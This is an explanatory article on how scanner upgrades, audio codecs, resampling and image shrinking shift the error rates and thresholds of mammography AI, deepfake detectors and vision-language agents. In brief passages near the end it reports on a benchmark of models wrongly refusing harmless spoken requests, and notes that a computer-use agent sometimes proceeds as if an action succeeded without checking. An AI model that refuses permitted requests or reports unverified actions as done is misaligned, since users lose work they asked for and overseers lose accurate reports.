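E has the highest score in both columns, so the AUC is 1 both times. With a threshold of 0.2712, the detector recalls only E before the upgrade, but B, C, D and E after it. Raising the threshold to 0.4319 restores the original decisions. Kheiron eventually set these two thresholds for versions 1.7 and 1.8.

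More generally, suppose an upgrade turns each score s into g(s), where g is strictly increasing. The women stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the share of women at or above a threshold t changes from P(s ≥ t) to P(g(s) ≥ t). Changing the threshold to g(t) restores the old decisions.

The actual change may have been more complicated. The study compared different women before and after the upgrade instead of processing the same X-rays with both versions, so its results can't be used to calculate g or a disagreement rate. The AUC of 0.95 covers images from both versions together, so the ranking may have been better with one version than the other.

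The threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, found that recall rates fell in some programs that adopted AI and rose in others. The difference appeared to depend on where the program set the threshold and how it resolved disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. Thresholds can fail in the same way outside medicine, for example in detectors of faked speech.

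### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

The researchers tested the two new thresholds on 45,444 screenings that Kheiron had not used to set them. These included 303 cancers that routine screening had found.

| | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 | 21,631 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 | 5,619 |
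| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 | 2,185 |

Recalibration avoided 16,012 false alarms but led to 21 more missed cancers, or about 760 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. The preset threshold was already far too low for version 1.7, before the upgrade, so these figures reflect both an unfamiliar scanner model and the software change.

Even with the new thresholds, Mia's recall rate was above the UK limit of 9%, so it would not have been acceptable as the only reader. Kheiron recommends using it together with human readers. Mia did flag 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings, after human readers have cleared the woman.

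In Aberdeen, Mia raised too many alarms. A shift in the other direction, which was not seen in the study, would make a detector miss cancers. For example, if a center applied the version 1.8 threshold of 0.4319 to a scanner still running version 1.7, such as the mobile unit, the threshold would be too high and Mia would probably miss more cancers. That error would also be harder to notice. A sharp rise in recalls is obvious within weeks, but a lower recall rate can look like an improvement, and a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening three years later.

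### How common are such differences?

The Aberdeen study covered one product at one center. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have affected the images, and the study did not isolate which were responsible for the jump. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute it to a change in sharpness that was hardly visible to the eye, which is plausible, but the Aberdeen study did not test this. They also link the jump to a later Hologic version, 1.10.0.412, although the Aberdeen study identifies the change from 1.7 to 1.8.

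A single Hologic upgrade, version 1.10.0.412, increased the X-ray dose for small breasts and offered optional changes to how the software displays the breast's edge and masks implants, according to the company's release notes. The dose affects what the detector records, so an upgrade can change the original measurement as well as its processing. Mackenzie and colleagues say manufacturers' notes are not always comprehensive.

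A UK audit collected the settings of 498 mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. It found seven scanner models, and each model was in use with two to seven software versions and three to ten image processing versions or settings. All five centers with Fujifilm scanners used different processing settings. Some Siemens scanners used 80% of the standard dose and others 150%. In a separate set of 26 Hologic scanners, one software version was still in use after ten years, while others disappeared within a year or two.

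The audit read settings from image files and did not run any AI, so it shows where shifts could occur but not whether they would affect a detector. Many updates may have no effect. Still, a national program that uses one threshold everywhere would rely on the detector to work the same way across all these configurations.

Training data can also lag behind the scanners in use. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) examined a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies. Of these, 45.8% came from one software configuration of an older Hologic scanner, the Lorad Selenia, and only 4.3% came from Selenia Dimensions scanners with software version 1.7 or 1.8.

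### Two trials in working clinics

The Aberdeen center later used Mia in live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), by de Vries, Lip and colleagues, reports results for 10,889 women screened in 2023. Because of the earlier finding, the center paused all hardware and software changes to its scanners during the study. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older data.

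Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a scanner software change between the studies may explain the increase. The center was also using a newer version of Mia, which makes the cause harder to identify.

The imperfect threshold did little damage because senior readers looked again at the images of any woman whom Mia flagged but the human readers had cleared. They reviewed 1,345 women this way, recalled 55 and found 11 additional cancers. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds. If Mia's flags had triggered recalls directly, all 1,345 women would have needed another appointment.

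A simpler pipeline failure affected more women than the threshold did. An old software error ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women never reached Mia. These women still received the usual two human readings, and their cancer detection and recall rates were similar to those of the other women. If the AI had replaced a reader, the center would have needed a way to notice the missing results.

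Google's mammography AI had a similar threshold problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested it on 115,973 past screenings from five UK services. On images from Hologic scanners, it recalled 10.9% of women screened on the newer Selenia Dimensions but 6.3% of those screened on the Lorad Selenia.

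The researchers then ran the AI in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting care. The AUC was 0.98, as in the earlier data, but with the initial thresholds the AI's recall rates were 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

This is weaker evidence about preprocessing than the Aberdeen upgrade, because the scanners, the mix of cases and the human readers' habits had all changed in the roughly eight years between the data used to choose the thresholds and the new images. But it confirms, with another company's product, that a detector can keep an excellent AUC and still need a new threshold.

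### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

A screening center cannot wait years for complete diagnoses before checking its AI. Kelly and colleagues instead used the recall rate, aiming to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. But the rates varied considerably from week to week, which made a real shift harder to detect.

Another option is to monitor the AI's scores, as Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues at the AI company Therapixel describe in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023). They compared the distribution of scores at four US centers with a reference distribution. The average correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998, which they interpreted as normal behavior, and they proposed that a low value could trigger an alert. Since nothing appears to have gone wrong at these centers, the results do not show whether the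 method would detect the effects of a scanner upgrade. An average for a whole center could also hide a jump in scores on one scanner.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues went further and corrected the scores automatically, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023). Several of them worked at Kheiron. Their method needs a reference set of scores from a familiar scanner and a set of recent scores from the new or upgraded one, but no diagnoses. It replaces each new score with the reference score of the same rank. A score higher than 90% of the recent scores, for example, becomes the score that is higher than 90% of the reference scores. If F is the cumulative distribution of the scores, the correction is:

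s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

The researchers trained their own detector and set its threshold on Hologic images. They then simulated a software upgrade by sharpening Hologic images and changing nothing else. The balance between missed cancers and false alarms shifted suddenly and substantially, and the correction quickly restored it. The experiment shows that sharpening alone can make a threshold unsuitable, but not that it caused the problem in Aberdeen.

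They also tested the detector on images from other manufacturers' scanners. On images from an IMS Giotto scanner, its Youden's index was 0.295 with the original threshold and 0.651 after correction. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. For Siemens and GE scanners, the index hardly changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between false positives and false negatives. About 250 recent cases were enough for good results, and a busy center can collect that many in days.

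The correction assumes that the share of women with cancer is roughly the same in both sets, and it can do harm if that assumption is wrong. If a new scanner serves a group with more cancer, their scores should be higher, and the correction would wrongly lower them. It also can't fix a poor ranking, because it never changes the order of the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the patient population too, and possibly waiting a few days before the correction takes effect so that a person can look for other causes.

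AI companies also update their own software, which changes the model rather than its input. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of a detector called Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screenings. The trade publication AuntMinnieEurope reports that the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For the 200 interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44.5%, but nearly a quarter of them changed category, with 24 losing the highest score and 23 gaining it. A center that updates its scanner and its AI at the same time would struggle to tell which one caused a change.

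### What device rules require

Mia had a CE mark, which indicates compliance with European Union rules, when its preset threshold proved unsuitable in Aberdeen. Approval of a medical device does not guarantee that its threshold will suit every scanner.

US rules address the problem partly through testing and labeling. The federal regulation *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) covers software that helps clinicians judge suspicious areas. It requires the manufacturer to test enough cases from important subsets, including those defined by how the scanner acquired the images, and to describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols on the label. It does not specifically mention the scanner's software version, so it does not clearly require a new test when a hospital upgrades from 1.7 to 1.8.

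*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers later changes more directly. It recommends that manufacturers monitor changes in a device's inputs as well as in its performance. But the recommendations are not binding, and FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications through the common 510(k) route, in which manufacturers show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Manufacturers must still manage risks and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. FDA put the final version of the guidance on the lower-priority "B-list" of its plans for fiscal year 2026.

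The agency also lets manufacturers get advance approval for certain changes to their AI through a "predetermined change control plan". The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the plan must list specific, limited and verifiable modifications, and that any change outside it will need a new submission. A plan could in principle allow an AI company to reset its threshold after a scanner upgrade, using a method the agency has already reviewed. This would speed up the repair, but the company would still have to find out about the upgrade.

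That is difficult because the scanner's manufacturer, the hospital and the AI company are usually separate organizations. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that a device's maker cannot fully control the environment where others use it. Mackenzie and colleagues want all three organizations, along with the medical physics services that check the equipment, to share responsibility and to test the AI throughout its life. They also warn that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse a scanner upgrade after finding that it made the AI less effective.

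## Audio resampling and compression in deepfake detection

A bank that screens phone calls for cloned voices often doesn't know how a caller's speech was processed before it reached the bank. The phone compresses the speech, the network may convert it to another format, and the bank's own software then resamples it for the detector. Each step can change the detector's error rate, and researchers published many of the measurements of these effects in 2026.

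### The missing upper half

A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, the number of measurements per second. Audio sampled at 16 kHz carries sound up to 8 kHz, but telephone audio sampled at 8 kHz carries it only up to 4 kHz. At the lower rate, a 5 kHz tone can produce exactly the same measurements as a 3 kHz tone, so software filters out everything above 4 kHz before converting a recording to that rate. This removes much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f".

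If a model needs 16 kHz audio, software can upsample a phone call. It computes each new measurement y as a weighted sum of the old measurements x:

y[m] = Σₙ x[n] k(m/F_new − n/F_old)

F_old and F_new are the sampling rates, and the kernel k determines how much weight each old measurement gets. The resampled audio has the right number of measurements per second, but the band from 4 to 8 kHz is nearly empty. Such audio is rare in the training data of a model trained on full-band recordings.

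*Dissecting Performance Degradation in Audio Source Separation Under Sampling Frequency Mismatch* (Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do worse on upsampled audio because it lacks high frequencies. The researchers used models trained on 44.1 kHz music to split songs into vocals, bass, drums and the rest, and gave them songs upsampled from 8 kHz. With one model, BSRNN, the quality of the separated vocals fell from 6.58 to 3.47 decibels, which means roughly twice as much distortion relative to the vocals.

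The researchers then filled the empty band with meaningless sound. Adding random noise to the upsampled song did not help, because the noise also covered the frequencies that were still intact. Adding noise to the kernel instead produced sound in the upper band that rose and fell with the music, and vocal quality recovered to 6.05 decibels. BSRNN's performance evidently depended more on having some sound in that band than on having the original content. But three of the seven models tested lost little from ordinary upsampling, so the problem depends on the model's design. The study also concerns music, and a deepfake detector might depend on the lost frequencies themselves.

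Having a neural network estimate the missing frequencies is a more ambitious repair, with mixed results. Basu, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, tried two such networks on Hindi speech. Speech recognizers made more mistakes with the restored audio than with plain upsampling, even though people thought the restored audio sounded better. But *CIS-BWE* (2025) reports that its own network lowered an older English recognizer's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken) from 6.14% to 3.9% for speech sampled at 8 kHz.

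This kind of processing is riskier when the audio then goes to a deepfake detector. *AUDDT* (2025) tested a detector that performed fairly well on telephone audio but labeled 82% of genuine recordings as fake when a neural network had enhanced the speech. The label was right in the sense that a machine had produced the sound, but the speaker and the words were real. A call center that cleans up its audio this way before screening it could reject most of its genuine customers.

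### What a codec discards

A codec is a method for compressing sound and reconstructing it. Uncompressed speech at 16 kHz with 16 bits per measurement takes 256 kilobits per second. G.711, the standard telephone codec, takes 64. As *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (2026) explains, it samples at 8 kHz, keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, and squeezes 16 bits into 8 on a logarithmic scale. The version called μ-law uses this curve for a measurement x between −1 and 1:

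F(x) = sign(x) ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

A quiet measurement of 0.01 becomes 0.23, while a loud one of 0.5 becomes 0.88. So the codec assigns nearly a quarter of its steps to the quietest 1% of the range, where listeners would notice errors most, and only about an eighth to the loudest half. A-law, the other version, uses a similar curve.

Other codecs compress audio more. GSM, used in early mobile phones, needs 13 kilobits per second because it stores the settings of a simple voice model plus a rough correction. MP3, AAC and Opus, which is common in internet calls, remove details that listeners are unlikely to notice. Neural codecs compress the most, some of them to below 1 kilobit per second. They use one network to turn short slices of sound into codes and another to generate a new waveform from those codes.

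Audio resampling and compression are designed to preserve what people hear. Deepfake detectors often rely on faint traces that people don't hear, so a codec can remove those traces without making a call sound much worse.

### Error rates by codec and bitrate

Studies of these detectors usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake equals the share of fakes missed. Guessing gives 50%. Because researchers recalculate this threshold for each test, the equal error rate doesn't reflect failures of a preset threshold like the one in Aberdeen.

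Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained three detectors on clean speech and tested them on speech sent through six codecs or phone connections. One detector, AASIST, is a neural network from 2022. The other two are simpler classifiers that use 36 and 4 measurements of each recording, respectively, such as the frequency of the voice's lowest resonance.

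| Route | AASIST | 36 measurements | 4 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 23.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| G.722 (16 kHz) | 26.0% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Opus (16 kHz) | 36.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| G.711 A-law (8 kHz) | 23.9% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| G.711 μ-law (8 kHz) | 24.5% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| GSM (8 kHz) | 35.8% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| Telephone network (8 kHz) | 46.7% | 31.1% | 21.6% |

Over the telephone network, AASIST performed close to chance. The losses had no simple relationship to the sampling rate. A-law removes half the frequencies but barely affected AASIST, whereas Opus at 16 kHz worsened its result by 13 points. The detector with 36 measurements instead had small losses at 16 kHz and larger ones at 8 kHz. Testing a detector with one codec is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another, and a codec that doesn't affect one detector may still affect others.

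AASIST's error rate was only 1.73% on an earlier test set from 2019, compared with 23.7% in the top row. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute the increase to unfamiliar methods of generating fakes, but this is doubtful because the 2019 test set already contained the same 13 methods. Whatever the cause, it was not one of the codecs, so comparing 1.73% with 46.7% would make the phone line's effect on the error rate look about twice as large as it was.

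Bitrate also affects detection. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested seven published detectors on three collections of real and fake speech. They compressed each recording at four bitrates with a randomly chosen codec (MP3, AAC or Opus), and separately with seven neural codecs. The table gives equal error rates for some of the detectors, and its last column shows the average across the neural codecs.

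| Detector and collection | Original | 96 kbit/s | 48 | 24 | 12 | Neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 0.83% | 0.91% | 1.01% | 2.30% | 13.13% | 7.54% |
| XLS-R-SLS, In-the-Wild | 7.46% | 9.22% | 9.91% | 13.32% | 27.43% | 25.43% |
| XLS-R-2B, ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.28% | 15.72% | 30.23% |
| XLS-R-2B, In-the-Wild | 1.32% | 1.37% | 1.50% | 1.71% | 6.18% | 27.77% |
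| XLS-R-2B, FoR | 1.01% | 1.06% | 3.71% | 9.80% | 35.67% | 51.20% |

Compression made almost no difference in most of these cases at 96 kilobits per second, but at 12 it multiplied some error rates by more than ten. On ASVspoof 2019, XLS-R-2B was the most accurate of the seven detectors on original audio and the least accurate after neural compression, so a buyer who chose by accuracy on original audio would have picked the worst detector for calls that use neural compression.

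In one case, however, compression improved detection. AASIST's error rate on the FoR collection fell from 44.13% on the original files to 16.12% after compression at 96 kilobits per second. Compression that light is hard to hear and can't have added evidence of which recordings were fake, so the detector was probably reacting to some detail of the original files that compression removed.

Commercial detectors now do much better than these research models on current fakes. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells detectors, describes an independent leaderboard run by Podonos. In October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems on the leaderboard classified at least 95% of the recordings correctly, at their default thresholds and across six file formats. Podonos has also prepared versions of the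 same recordings for nine combinations of phone codec and bitrate, but it had published no results for them by the end of that month, so the public record does not yet show how well the leading products work on phone calls.

### Real voices that look fake, and fakes that look real

An equal error rate cannot be used to tell whether a codec has damaged the genuine speech or the fakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured the two effects separately by compressing only one type of speech at a time. They first compared compressed genuine speech with uncompressed fakes, where a high error means that compression makes real voices seem fake. They then compared uncompressed genuine speech with compressed fakes, where a high error means that compression hides the signs of a fake.

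At low bitrates, the neural codecs DAC and EnCodec produced high error in the first comparison and low error in the second. They mainly made genuine speech look fake, while X-Codec mainly made fakes harder to detect. If a bank used a fixed threshold, DAC or EnCodec would lead it to reject more customers, and X-Codec would let more impostors through. When the researchers compressed both the genuine and the fake speech with DAC at 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's equal error rate was 63.47%. That is worse than guessing, so the detector tended to score real voices as more likely to be fake than the fake ones.

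Training can make detectors more vulnerable to compression. Many speech generators use a neural codec's decoder to produce their final waveform. Developers of detectors often lack access to those generators, so some instead pass real recordings through a neural codec and label the results as fake. XLS-R-2B and two of the other detectors that Abdullah and colleagues tested were trained on such examples. These detectors are very good at catching fakes from codec-based generators, with error rates as low as 3.67% on one dataset. But they also had some of the largest drops in performance on compressed speech, presumably because they treat the codec's traces as proof of forgery. A real voice message from an app that used such a codec would contain the same traces.

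### A sampling rate as a giveaway

*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a competition entry that used an even simpler clue, the sampling rate. The contest, ImageCLEF, required teams to sort 11,520 recordings into real and fake, and many of the fakes came from competing teams. Of these recordings, 10,080 had a sampling rate of 16 kHz, 480 had 22.05 kHz and 960 had 24 kHz. All the real reference recordings were at 16 kHz, so the researchers guessed that the files at other rates came from competitors who had left their speech generator's output at its original rate. They labeled all 1,440 of those files, 12.5% of the test set, as fake without regard to the sound.

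The entry caught every fake made by a competing team, but the organizers' labels are not public, so it is unknown how many of these the rule caught. The entry also labeled 11.25% of a held-out set of real recordings as fake. The entry's team suspects that some of these recordings were stored at other sampling rates, and notes that 11.25% is close to 12.5%. This is weak evidence, because the 11.25% is a share of real recordings and the 12.5% is a share of all files. The team had also decided in advance to label only the 960 least suspicious files as real, and this quota alone could have produced false alarms.

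Suppose a test contains 900 real recordings at 16 kHz and 100 fakes at 24 kHz. A rule that labels every 24 kHz file as fake gets all 1,000 right. If a company deploys the rule behind a serving stack that resamples every upload to 16 kHz, the rule catches none of the fakes. If the stack converts everything to 24 kHz instead, the rule flags all 900 real recordings. The voices are the same in all three cases. The rule did well in the test because the people who prepared the files used different sample rates for real and fake recordings, and resampling removes that difference.

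A programmer can easily delete an explicit rule like this one, but it is harder to notice when a trained model has learned the clue by itself. In an experiment on its own fakes, the team applied a median filter, a simple smoothing step, to see if that would disguise them. One of its detectors had an AUC of only 0.634 on the unfiltered fakes, but about 0.999 after filtering. The team concluded that processing a fake makes it easier to catch. A simpler reading is that the detector had learned to recognize the filter, which would not help it catch unfiltered fakes.

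Video has the same problem with frame rates. *LADDER* (Chen and Xu, 2026) presents a detector for lip-sync fakes, in which software alters a person's mouth to match new audio. The detector uses only the movement of 64 points around the lips, not the soundtrack or the picture. In one multilingual collection, the share of videos at 30 frames per second was 36.3 percentage points higher among real videos than fakes in French, but 76.8 points higher among fakes in Russian. Without correction, the detector's accuracy in each language correlated with this difference at 0.69.

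Converting all the lip movements to 25 frames per second reduced the correlation to 0.215 for the trained part of the detector. It also lowered the average AUC on another collection by about 0.05 for lightly compressed videos and 0.07 for heavily compressed ones. Part of the loss occurred because the lower rate removes fast mouth movements that help distinguish real videos from fake ones. Converting everything to one rate is still the better choice for a service that accepts uploads from anywhere, but testing should use the same conversion as deployment.

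### A 1% false alarm rate that became 15%, then 26%

Chen and Xu also tested whether a detection threshold set on one dataset would work on another. They chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the real videos in AVLips, the dataset they had trained the detector on, and applied it unchanged to 202 real videos from LipSyncTIMIT at two levels of H.264 video compression. The detector flagged 15.2% of these videos with light compression and 25.7% with heavy compression.

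The rise from 1% to 15.2% came with a switch to a new collection with different speakers, cameras and frame rates, so compression explains an unknown part of the rise and perhaps none of it. Stronger compression of the same 202 videos then raised the figure from 15.2% to 25.7%, an increase of 10.5 points, or about 21 more people wrongly flagged. This effect might have been larger or smaller on the original collection, where the researchers did not repeat the comparison.

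The researchers fixed the false alarm rate by recomputing the average and spread of the scores with only 20 real videos from the new collection. The detector then flagged between 0.7% and 1.3% of real videos. But a similar correction with 50 videos left the detector catching only 13% of the fakes from one generator and 2% of those from another, even with light compression. Its AUC for the second generator was 0.793, which would mislead anyone who needed a low false alarm rate into thinking the detector was usable.

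### Recognizers and voice assistants

Many voice services first turn speech into text, and a filter that reads the transcript can only catch words that the recognizer got right. *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026) isolates the effect of compression on a small Turkish recognizer by comparing the same recordings before and after compression. On three test collections, A-law telephone audio raised the word error rate by 3.7 to 4.9 percentage points. Opus raised it by 5.2 to 8.0 points at 6 kilobits per second, but by no more than 1.4 points at 12.

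Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hindi. GSM consistently increased errors, while Opus had little effect. Limiting the audio to the telephone band without a codec also did little harm, which suggests that GSM's coding caused much of the damage. In the Podonos recordings, Whisper got 11.0% of words wrong after GSM and 4.4% after A-law, compared with 2.0 to 4.0% after the newer codecs that keep more frequencies. Each codec processed different recordings, so small differences in error rates may come from the recordings rather than the codecs.

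A speech detector can do more harm than any of these codecs. Services often run one before the speech recognizer so that the recognizer doesn't have to process silence. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), the recognizer Whisper had a word error rate of 11.5% on whispered speech. Adding a speech detector raised the rate to 42.9%, mostly because the detector dropped words before Whisper received them. The same setup had an error rate of 1.0% on normal speech, so a test on normal speech would not have revealed the problem. The whispered test had only 16 recordings, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

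Newer voice assistants process sound directly, without a transcript. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in simulated customer service calls. The assistants completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clear speech and 26 to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. All the calls went through the telephone codec G.711, so the decline does not measure the effect of the codec. The study measured whether the assistants finished their tasks, not whether they refused harmful ones.

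There is little evidence on how audio quality affects refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) examines whether models wrongly refuse harmless spoken requests when background sounds should make the innocent meaning clear. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared spoken with written prompts and found that one model gave somewhat more toxic answers to speech and another to text. Both show that the form of a request can matter, but neither isolates the effect of a codec or sampling rate. A model that refuses a dangerous request in studio-quality audio may well refuse it over a bad connection too, but little published data supports that assumption, and a misheard word could make a refusal more or less likely.

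### Training with compressed speech

The most common remedy is codec augmentation, which means compressing some of the training recordings. Sukhdeve and colleagues tried this with G.711, GSM and Opus. For the detector with 36 measurements, the gap between the best and worst route shrank from 13.1 percentage points to about 2. The detector with four measurements was already stable and did not improve. Most of the codecs in training also appeared in the test, so the experiment shows that a detector can adapt to codecs it was trained on, but not how well it would handle a new one.

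Abdullah and colleagues added consistency training, which works like the paired-photo method for phones. Here each pair is a recording in its original form and after a neural codec, and the second penalty is for differences between the model's internal descriptions of the two. The paper's headline result is an average error rate of 12.77% on speech from neural codecs, compared with 28.67% for the seven published detectors. The same model without this training is a fairer comparison:

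| Collection | Original, before | Original, after | Neural codecs, before | Neural codecs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.34% | 1.13% | 6.92% | 5.15% |
| In-the-Wild | 8.28% | 18.04% | 23.53% | 23.44% |
| FoR | 11.35% | 2.24% | 41.93% | 9.82% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the FoR dataset. On In-the-Wild, which consists of deepfakes and genuine speech found online, the error rate hardly changed on compressed speech and more than doubled on uncompressed speech. Training with a single codec, Higgs Audio V2, worked better there, with error rates of 7.28% on uncompressed speech and 19.34% on compressed speech. The baseline was also not trained on compressed speech, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the consistency penalty and how much from ordinary augmentation.

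A detector that ignores codec traces will accept more genuine calls, but it also loses evidence that helps identify fakes from codec-based generators. On one collection of such fakes, the error rate rose from 21.81% to 31.28% after training with all seven codecs, though on another it fell from 29.39% to 23.09%. Developers have to decide whether rejecting genuine calls or accepting fakes is worse for their service, and testing only on clean files doesn't help them decide.

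Kim, Park and colleagues modified the codec, DAC, instead of the detector. They added small trainable parts to it and penalized it during training whenever the detector AASIST misjudged the reconstructed speech. At 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's error rate fell from 63.47% to 13.66%. The bitrate did not increase, and the sound quality was similar to that of a version trained only for quality. The error rate of RawNet2, a detector not used in the training, fell from 25.74% to 13.20%. Both results come from the collection of fakes that the researchers used for training. The method also requires the codec's maker to cooperate, and a bank cannot choose which codec its callers' phones use.

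## Images sent to chat models and screen-operating agents

Chat models that accept images as well as text are called vision-language models. If a customer sends an image that is too large for a hosted model, the provider usually shrinks it on its own servers. This makes little difference to a chat about a holiday photo, but it can matter when a model reads small print, screens uploads for prohibited content or operates a computer from screenshots.

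### From picture to tokens

Most vision-language models cut an image into small squares called patches and convert these into tokens, which they process together with the tokens of the written request. More pixels generally mean more tokens and higher costs, so developers limit input size. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models that do this in several ways. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP have small fixed inputs, 336 and 224 pixels wide, and shrink larger images to fit. Llama 3.2 divides a large image into tiles. Others, such as Qwen2.5-VL, accept images of different sizes, usually up to a limit on the total number of pixels.

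The large hosted models mostly use the last approach. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule for the company's Claude models. Each patch is 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of width w and height h costs

tokens = ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Older Claude models allow 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels on the longer side, and models from Claude 4.7 onward allow 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels. If an image exceeds either limit, the service shrinks it to the largest size that fits. A scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the older models' limit on length, but it costs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. The service therefore reduces it to 924 by 1,307, which removes about a quarter of its pixels.

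OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for most of its current models and lets the developer choose a level of detail. The table below applies the two companies' published rules to a screenshot of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, a common desktop monitor size.

| Model and setting | Size after shrinking |
|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,560 × 1,440 (unchanged) |
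| GPT-5.1, default | 1,365 × 768, in six tiles |
| GPT-5.4, default | 2,048 × 1,152 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,560 × 1,440 (unchanged) |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 288 |

If a developer doesn't choose an image detail level, OpenAI's service uses "auto", which means "high" on GPT-5.4 but "original" on GPT-5.5 and later models. A company that switches from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and changes nothing else therefore gives the new model 56% more pixels of the same screenshot, so any change in behavior could come from the model or the image size.

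Google instead sets a token budget for each image. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 1,120 tokens for an image by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest, which Google recommends for operating computers. A video frame gets 70 tokens by default, a sixteenth of the default for a still image. Google recommends a higher setting for videos with dense text.

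Low resolution can reduce accuracy. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* tested GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro Vision, a set of college-level questions that the model has to read from images. The model scored 79.0% with the "auto" detail setting and 65.2% with "low", which shrinks images to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. The low setting did not save money, because the model wrote more reasoning at that setting.

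Preprocessing can also discard content. Anthropic's *Vision* states that Claude uses only the first frame of an animated image. A moderation service that passed animated GIFs straight to Claude would therefore miss anything that users see only in later frames.

### A click in the wrong place

An agent that operates a computer works in a loop. An application takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, the model returns an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the application carries it out. The coordinates usually refer to the image the model received, which may be smaller than the screen.

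Suppose the screen is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels and the application halves each side of the screenshot, to 1,280 by 720. The model finds the right button at (600, 400) in the small image. To click it, the application has to scale the coordinates back up:

x_screen = x_image × (screen width / image width) = 600 × 2,560/1,280 = 1,200

y_screen = y_image × (screen height / image height) = 400 × 1,440/720 = 800

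If the programmer leaves out this step, the mouse clicks at (600, 400) on the full-size screen, 600 pixels too far left and 400 too high. That spot may be empty, or it may contain a button that deletes a file or sends an unfinished email. The model has identified the right button, so testing only its answers on screenshots would not reveal the error.

The error grows with the target's distance from the top left corner of the screen. A click meant for a button centered at (60, 40) lands at (30, 20), which may still be inside the button. A quick trial that opens a menu in the top left corner can therefore succeed, even though clicks far from that corner will miss by hundreds of pixels.

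One wrong click can also lead to further errors. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* guide, Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click followed by typing, and the text goes into whatever field the click selected. The guide also warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had succeeded, without checking the result.

The provider can cause the same mismatch by shrinking a screenshot that the application sent at full size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls a mismatch between the expected and actual image sizes the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The company reports a "significant accuracy degradation" when screenshots exceed the size limits, but gives no error rates.

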